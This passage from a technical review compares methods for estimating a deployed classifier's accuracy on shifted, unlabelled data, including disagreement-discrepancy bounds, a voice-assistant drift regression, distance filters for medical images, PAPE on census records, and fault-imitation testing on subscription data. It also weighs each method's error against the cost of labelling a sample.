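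where n_B and n_T are the numbers of base and target inputs, and the base error and Δ come from held-out samples. For example, suppose the base error is 8 per cent and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3 per cent of base inputs and 28 per cent of target inputs. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the limit is 8 + 25 + 3.4 = 36.4 per cent, so accuracy is at least 63.6 per cent. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of the tests, the last term grows to about 19 points.

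The Ben-David bound covers the worst pair of classifiers in a family. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is much tighter because it fixes the classifier and searches only for a critic. The critics are linear and take either the network's features or its logits as input. The bound assumes that the shift increases the classifier's disagreement with the true labels by no more than it increases its disagreement with the worst critic that training can find. This assumption is natural, but apart from sampling error it is equivalent to the bound itself, so a user can't confirm it without labels.

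They tested the bound on 11 collections of images. The table gives the average absolute difference between predicted and true error, in percentage points, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted. The first two columns of figures are for ordinary features, and the last is for networks trained adversarially to make base and target data look alike.

| Method | Average distance | Within prediction | Within prediction, adversarial |
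|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 18% |
| DIS², features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| DIS², logits | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| DIS², logits, without the last term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would predict an error at least as high as the true one about half the time. ATC did so on 30 per cent of the shifts and was too optimistic on the rest. The bound with logits held on 99 per cent, as it should with δ = 0.01, but it was 15 points from the true error on average. Without the sampling term, its accuracy is close to that of the point estimates, and it still holds on three quarters of the shifts.

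Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures in the last column. A critic with a large discrepancy can serve as a domain classifier, since its disagreement with the main classifier indicates that an input comes from the target. Adversarial training removes the features that a domain classifier needs, so it also weakens the critic, even if the main classifier still makes many mistakes on the target.

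The bound also depends on how well training finds the critic. Disagreement is a count and has no gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that training with Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute can select the wrong critic even with unlimited data. An ideal critic with no limit on its complexity would disagree with the classifier on exactly the inputs that are more common in the target data than in the base data. The best critic under the substitute may disagree on a different set, which makes its discrepancy too small and the error limit too low.

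Their replacement found a larger discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of the cases they tested, and did much better on target data chosen to be difficult. A larger discrepancy makes the bound more likely to hold, but looser. An unrestricted critic would find the largest discrepancy, but it would measure only how much the two sets of inputs differ, as the proxy A-distance does, regardless of the task. The bound is therefore useful only if the critic is simple enough to rule out implausible labels but flexible enough to produce at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels would.

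## Monitoring deployed models: speech, medical images and tabular data

Once a model is in use, its owner must regularly decide whether to leave it running, retrain it or switch it off. An accuracy estimate from unlabelled data is useful if it improves these decisions. The main alternative is to label a small sample of the new data.

### What an estimate is worth in labels

If a model's accuracy is p, a random sample of n labels measures it with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 400, this is 2 percentage points. The average absolute error of such a sample is about 0.8 times the standard error, so an estimator with a mean absolute error of e is as accurate as a sample of

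$$n \approx \frac{0.64\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

When a model's accuracy is 80 per cent, an estimate with an error of 5 points is about as accurate as one measured on 40 labelled examples. An error of 2 points corresponds to about 250 labelled examples, and an error of 1 point to about 1,000.

Many of the estimates in earlier sections look poor on this scale. On tissue images from other hospitals, the best estimator that Lu and colleagues tested was off by 5.7 points, about the error expected from a random sample of 30 labelled images. A random sample also has a known margin of error, while an estimator can stay biased however many unlabelled images it gets. The estimator has the advantage when labels arrive late, or when someone has to check many models every few weeks.

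### A voice assistant over three years

Do, Gaspers and colleagues at Amazon applied the regression to a commercial German voice assistant in *Predicting temporal performance drop of deployed production spoken language understanding models*. For a request such as "play Hello by Adele", the model must recognise that the user wants music and identify the song and the artist. Its error rate counts mistakes in either task.

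The data come from four domains, each with 52 consecutive cycles of three weeks. In every cycle, the team trained a new model, tested it on data from the same period, and tested it again on data from the next. The regression predicts the change in error rate between the two tests. Its inputs include:

- how much farther the new requests lie from the training data than the old ones do, measured between average feature vectors;
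- the average p-value of t-tests that compare the datasets one feature at a time;
- the distance between the old and new requests after grouping them by the model's predictions;
- the accuracy of a domain classifier that tells the old requests from the new ones, much like the proxy A-distance;
- the model's average confidence in each period.

Do and colleagues computed the distances with features from a general language model and again with the assistant's own features. Removing the assistant's features harmed the results much more than removing the general model's, which agrees with the advantage of PAD* over PAD on product reviews.

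Do and colleagues used the regression to decide whether a model could stay in use. A model was safe to keep if its error rate would rise by no more than a set limit. For a limit of one or two percentage points, they kept a model only if the regression predicted no rise. The table uses a limit of one point. Its column of equivalent labels is only a rough guide, because it assumes an accuracy of 80 per cent and treats each request as either right or wrong.

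| Domain | Actual change in error rate (points) | Mean absolute error (points) | Equivalent labels per cycle | Safe among kept models | Safe among all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | −2.9 to 2.8 | 0.88 | 1,300 | 94% | 88% |
| Shopping | −6.1 to 4.1 | 1.88 | 290 | 81% | 71% |
| Video | −7.5 to 10.0 | 2.99 | 115 | 65% | 62% |
| Smart home | −4.0 to 3.3 | 1.22 | 690 | 81% | 85% |

Matching these errors by labelling would take about 2,400 requests every three weeks, but some of the regression's apparent saving may come simply from the error rate usually changing little. The regression's error is smallest for music, where the error rate changed least, and Do and colleagues do not report the error from always predicting the average change. In the smart-home domain, choosing models at random would have been slightly safer than using the regression.

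A false alarm leads to an unnecessary update, which takes computing and annotation. A missed drop leaves customers with a worse assistant, which Do and colleagues consider more serious. They therefore care more about the share of kept models that are safe than about how many updates the method avoids.

They also tested the decision itself on a longer series of 61 music cycles. A decision to keep the old model was right if its error rate on later data was within a point of the updated model's. This is a better test, because harder requests raise the error rate of both models, and retraining would not help. The published percentages imply that the method skipped 45 of 60 updates and was right about 37 of them. Skipping 45 at random would have been right about 34 or 35 times. The regression therefore made two or three fewer bad decisions than random skipping would have in three and a half years,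 and a difference that small could be partly luck.

A live system might do worse, because it can fit its regression only on past cycles. The five-fold cross-validation used by Do and colleagues predicts some early cycles from a regression fitted on later ones.

### Distance as a filter for medical images

Confidence is least trustworthy on images unlike anything the model saw in training. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* therefore uses distance to decide which predictions to trust, and needs no regression or labelled shifted data. Combined with average thresholded confidence (ATC), the procedure is:

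1. Compute the features of the training images, or of a random 50,000 if there are more.
2. For each held-out base image, average the distances to its 25 nearest training images. Find the limit that 99 per cent of these averages fall below.
3. Compute the same average for each target image. Count the prediction as correct only if the distance is below the limit and the confidence is above ATC's threshold.

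Suppose 800 of 1,000 new X-rays pass the confidence threshold, but 100 of these are too far from the training images. ATC estimates an accuracy of 80 per cent, and the filtered version estimates 70 per cent.

The filter counts every distant image as a mistake, so it can only lower an estimate. This usually helps, because ATC tends to overestimate accuracy. But it would make the estimate worse on easy images like Caltech's if they fell beyond the distance limit. Distant images do tend to be misclassified in the Camelyon17 tissue data, where a region of feature space with few base images contained a very high proportion of the errors.

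A refined version sets a separate distance limit for each class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others. The filter can also be combined with agreement between two models trained from different random seeds. A prediction then counts as correct if the models agree and the image is close enough to the training data.

The experiments covered 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 models for each. Three used medical or biological images: tumour detection under different staining protocols, nine types of tissue from other sites, and cells under 1,139 genetic treatments. The filter with separate limits for each class significantly improved on plain ATC in every task except wildlife photographs. The median reduction in error was 30 per cent, but only 13 per cent when ATC also had separate thresholds for each class, so treating the classes separately accounts for part of the gain. The median reduction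 was 27 per cent against confidence optimal transport. The agreement estimates improved on every dataset.

Reducing an estimate's error by 30 per cent improves it as much as doubling a labelled sample would. An estimate that had been as accurate as one from 30 labelled tissue images would now match one from about 60. That is still a weak basis for a hospital to decide whether to switch on a classifier. If the estimate misses a drop in accuracy, the classifier could miss tumours, while a false alarm delays a useful tool or sends pathologists back to reading every slide. Labelling a few hundred images first would be safer if the hospital can afford it.

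The filter may be more useful afterwards, because it flags individual images that an expert should look at. The hospital could not measure accuracy from these images alone, because they are not a random sample. The developer would also have to supply the training features, which amount to about 100 million numbers for 50,000 images with 2,048 features each.

### Census records in batches of 2,000

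Business data in tables have far fewer features than images, so estimating which kinds of record have become more common is easier. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, use this to correct a model's confidence for the shift. Most of them work for NannyML, a company that makes software for monitoring models. Their method, PAPE, is for yes-or-no predictions:

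1. Train a domain classifier to tell base records from target records. If it gives a base record the probability h of coming from the target, the record's weight is (n_B/n_T) · h/(1 − h), where n_B and n_T are the numbers of base and target records.
2. Using the labelled base records and these weights, fit a function that turns the model's score into the probability that the answer is yes.
3. Apply the function to the target records, and average the probability that each prediction is right.

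Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to equal numbers of younger and older people in the base data, and the correct answer is yes for 80 per cent of the younger people and 60 per cent of the older people. Ordinary calibration leaves the score at 0.70. If younger people outnumber older people three to one among target records with that score, PAPE raises it to 0.75.

PAPE is related to importance weighting and makes the same assumptions, including covariate shift. It averages probabilities instead of the model's right and wrong answers on individual base records, which should make it less noisy.

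The benchmark uses American census records from 50 states for five tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job. Białek and colleagues trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated accuracy for batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After removing unsuitable cases, they had 959 model-dataset combinations and more than 36,000 batches.

They divided each error by the standard error of accuracy in a sample of 2,000, which is about 0.9 points at 80 per cent accuracy. The last column of the table shows how many records in a batch someone would have to label to get the same root mean squared error. This number comes from the formula for sampling without replacement, which gives an error of √(2000/m − 1) on this scale when m of the 2,000 records are labelled.

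| Estimator | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Equivalent labels per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.88 | 215 |
| Reverse classification | 2.31 | 5.41 | 65 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 | 4.31 | 100 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.79 | 230 |
| DoC with regression | 1.13 | 1.80 | 470 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.75 | 490 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.40 | 675 |
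| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 | 760 |

Matching these estimates by labelling data would take many more labels than matching those for images, mainly because the data changed so little. Even assuming that accuracy had stayed the same was as good as labelling 215 records. PAPE's average error is also close to the 0.8 that Białek and colleagues would expect from random fluctuation between batches if the data had not shifted.

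The regression on difference of confidences (DoC) clearly improved on assuming no change, but it was no better than calibrated confidence. This may be because Białek and colleagues made its fitting sets by repeatedly resampling the 2016 records. If they drew the records purely at random, the fitting sets differed only by chance, and the slope reflects how well confidence tracks correctness from one person to the next. In that case, the regression amounts to a simple recalibration. Białek and colleagues cite the Fréchet regression but did not test it.

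They also estimated the F1 score, which matters for rare events such as fraud, where accuracy is a poor guide. F1 combines the share of yes predictions that are right with the share of true yes cases that the model finds. DoC's error in estimating F1 was 2.56, compared with 2.53 for assuming no change and 0.90 for PAPE.

A company would use such an estimate to decide whether to retrain the model or change how it acts on the predictions. If a drop in accuracy is missed, the company can keep losing money until the true outcomes arrive, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary retraining. The old accuracy figure is good enough if accuracy moves by less than two standard errors, so the estimates are mainly useful for detecting larger changes, where PAPE's lead over the other methods was widest.

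### Changed customers or a broken data feed

The covariate shift assumption can also fail because of a data-processing error. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software can't match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros.

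Suppose 20 per cent of subscribers in the base data have zero activity. Of these, 60 per cent leave, compared with 10 per cent of active subscribers. A model that predicts departure for everyone with zero activity is right 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84 per cent of the time. Now the share with zero activity rises to 60 per cent:

- If they have really stopped listening, and inactive people are as likely to leave as before, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 72 per cent.
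- If the software has wrongly set half the active subscribers to zero, only 10 per cent of those will leave. Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 52 per cent.

As in the earlier X-ray example, the unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any discrepancy measure gives the same value whether the fall is 12 points or 32.

Leest and colleagues tested this on real subscription data with simulated changes. They compared importance weighting, which assumes that the population changed, with an optimal transport method that matches new records to old ones and carries over the labels. The transport method, which is different from confidence optimal transport, suits recording faults because they don't change the true outcomes. The table gives the errors in F1, in points out of 100.

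| Change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Label-preserving transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers less active | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Activity wrongly set to zero | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works only for the change it assumes. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the best estimate, probably because the two changes moved F1 in opposite directions. In that case, the size of the shift would be especially misleading for estimating F1.

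They use the data system's records, such as a log of failed matches, to find out what broke, then damage the labelled base data in the same way and at the same rate. They weight the damaged data to resemble the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and measure the model's accuracy on the result. Because they try to build one labelled dataset that imitates the target, they don't need to fit a line as Deng and Zheng do.

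The main experiment used 12 public datasets from the TableShift benchmark, along with data on subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The table gives the errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after simulated faults that left values missing.

| Estimator | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
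| Label-preserving transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Imitate the population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Imitate the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Imitate both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Imitating both changes also gave the lowest error in most of the other tests, including those with outdated values or changed units. These results assume that the engineers know exactly what broke. In another test with four simultaneous faults, the error was larger when the engineers knew about fewer of them, but knowing about one still gave a lower average error than importance weighting for every dataset and measure. The faults were all artificial, and real systems can have much longer processing chains.

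The estimate helps engineers decide whether to switch to a fallback and which fault to repair first. In a 12-week simulation on the subscription data, a failed match affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. An alarm based on the size of the shift could have led engineers to repair the wrong fault first. In week 9, the method correctly identified a change in currency units as the fault most worth repairing. Without the population weighting, it would have estimated that this repair would do slight harm.

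The method also missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled from the week before. The simulated faults had not caused this drop.

At 80 per cent accuracy, the errors from imitating both changes are about as large as those from labelling a random sample of 350 cases on TableShift or 120 on the subscription data. A company might be able to pay for a check of that size for loans or medical records. Subscription labels can't be bought early, because nobody knows whether a customer has left until 37 days after the prediction, so a labelled sample could not have revealed the drop in week 8 until more than five weeks later.
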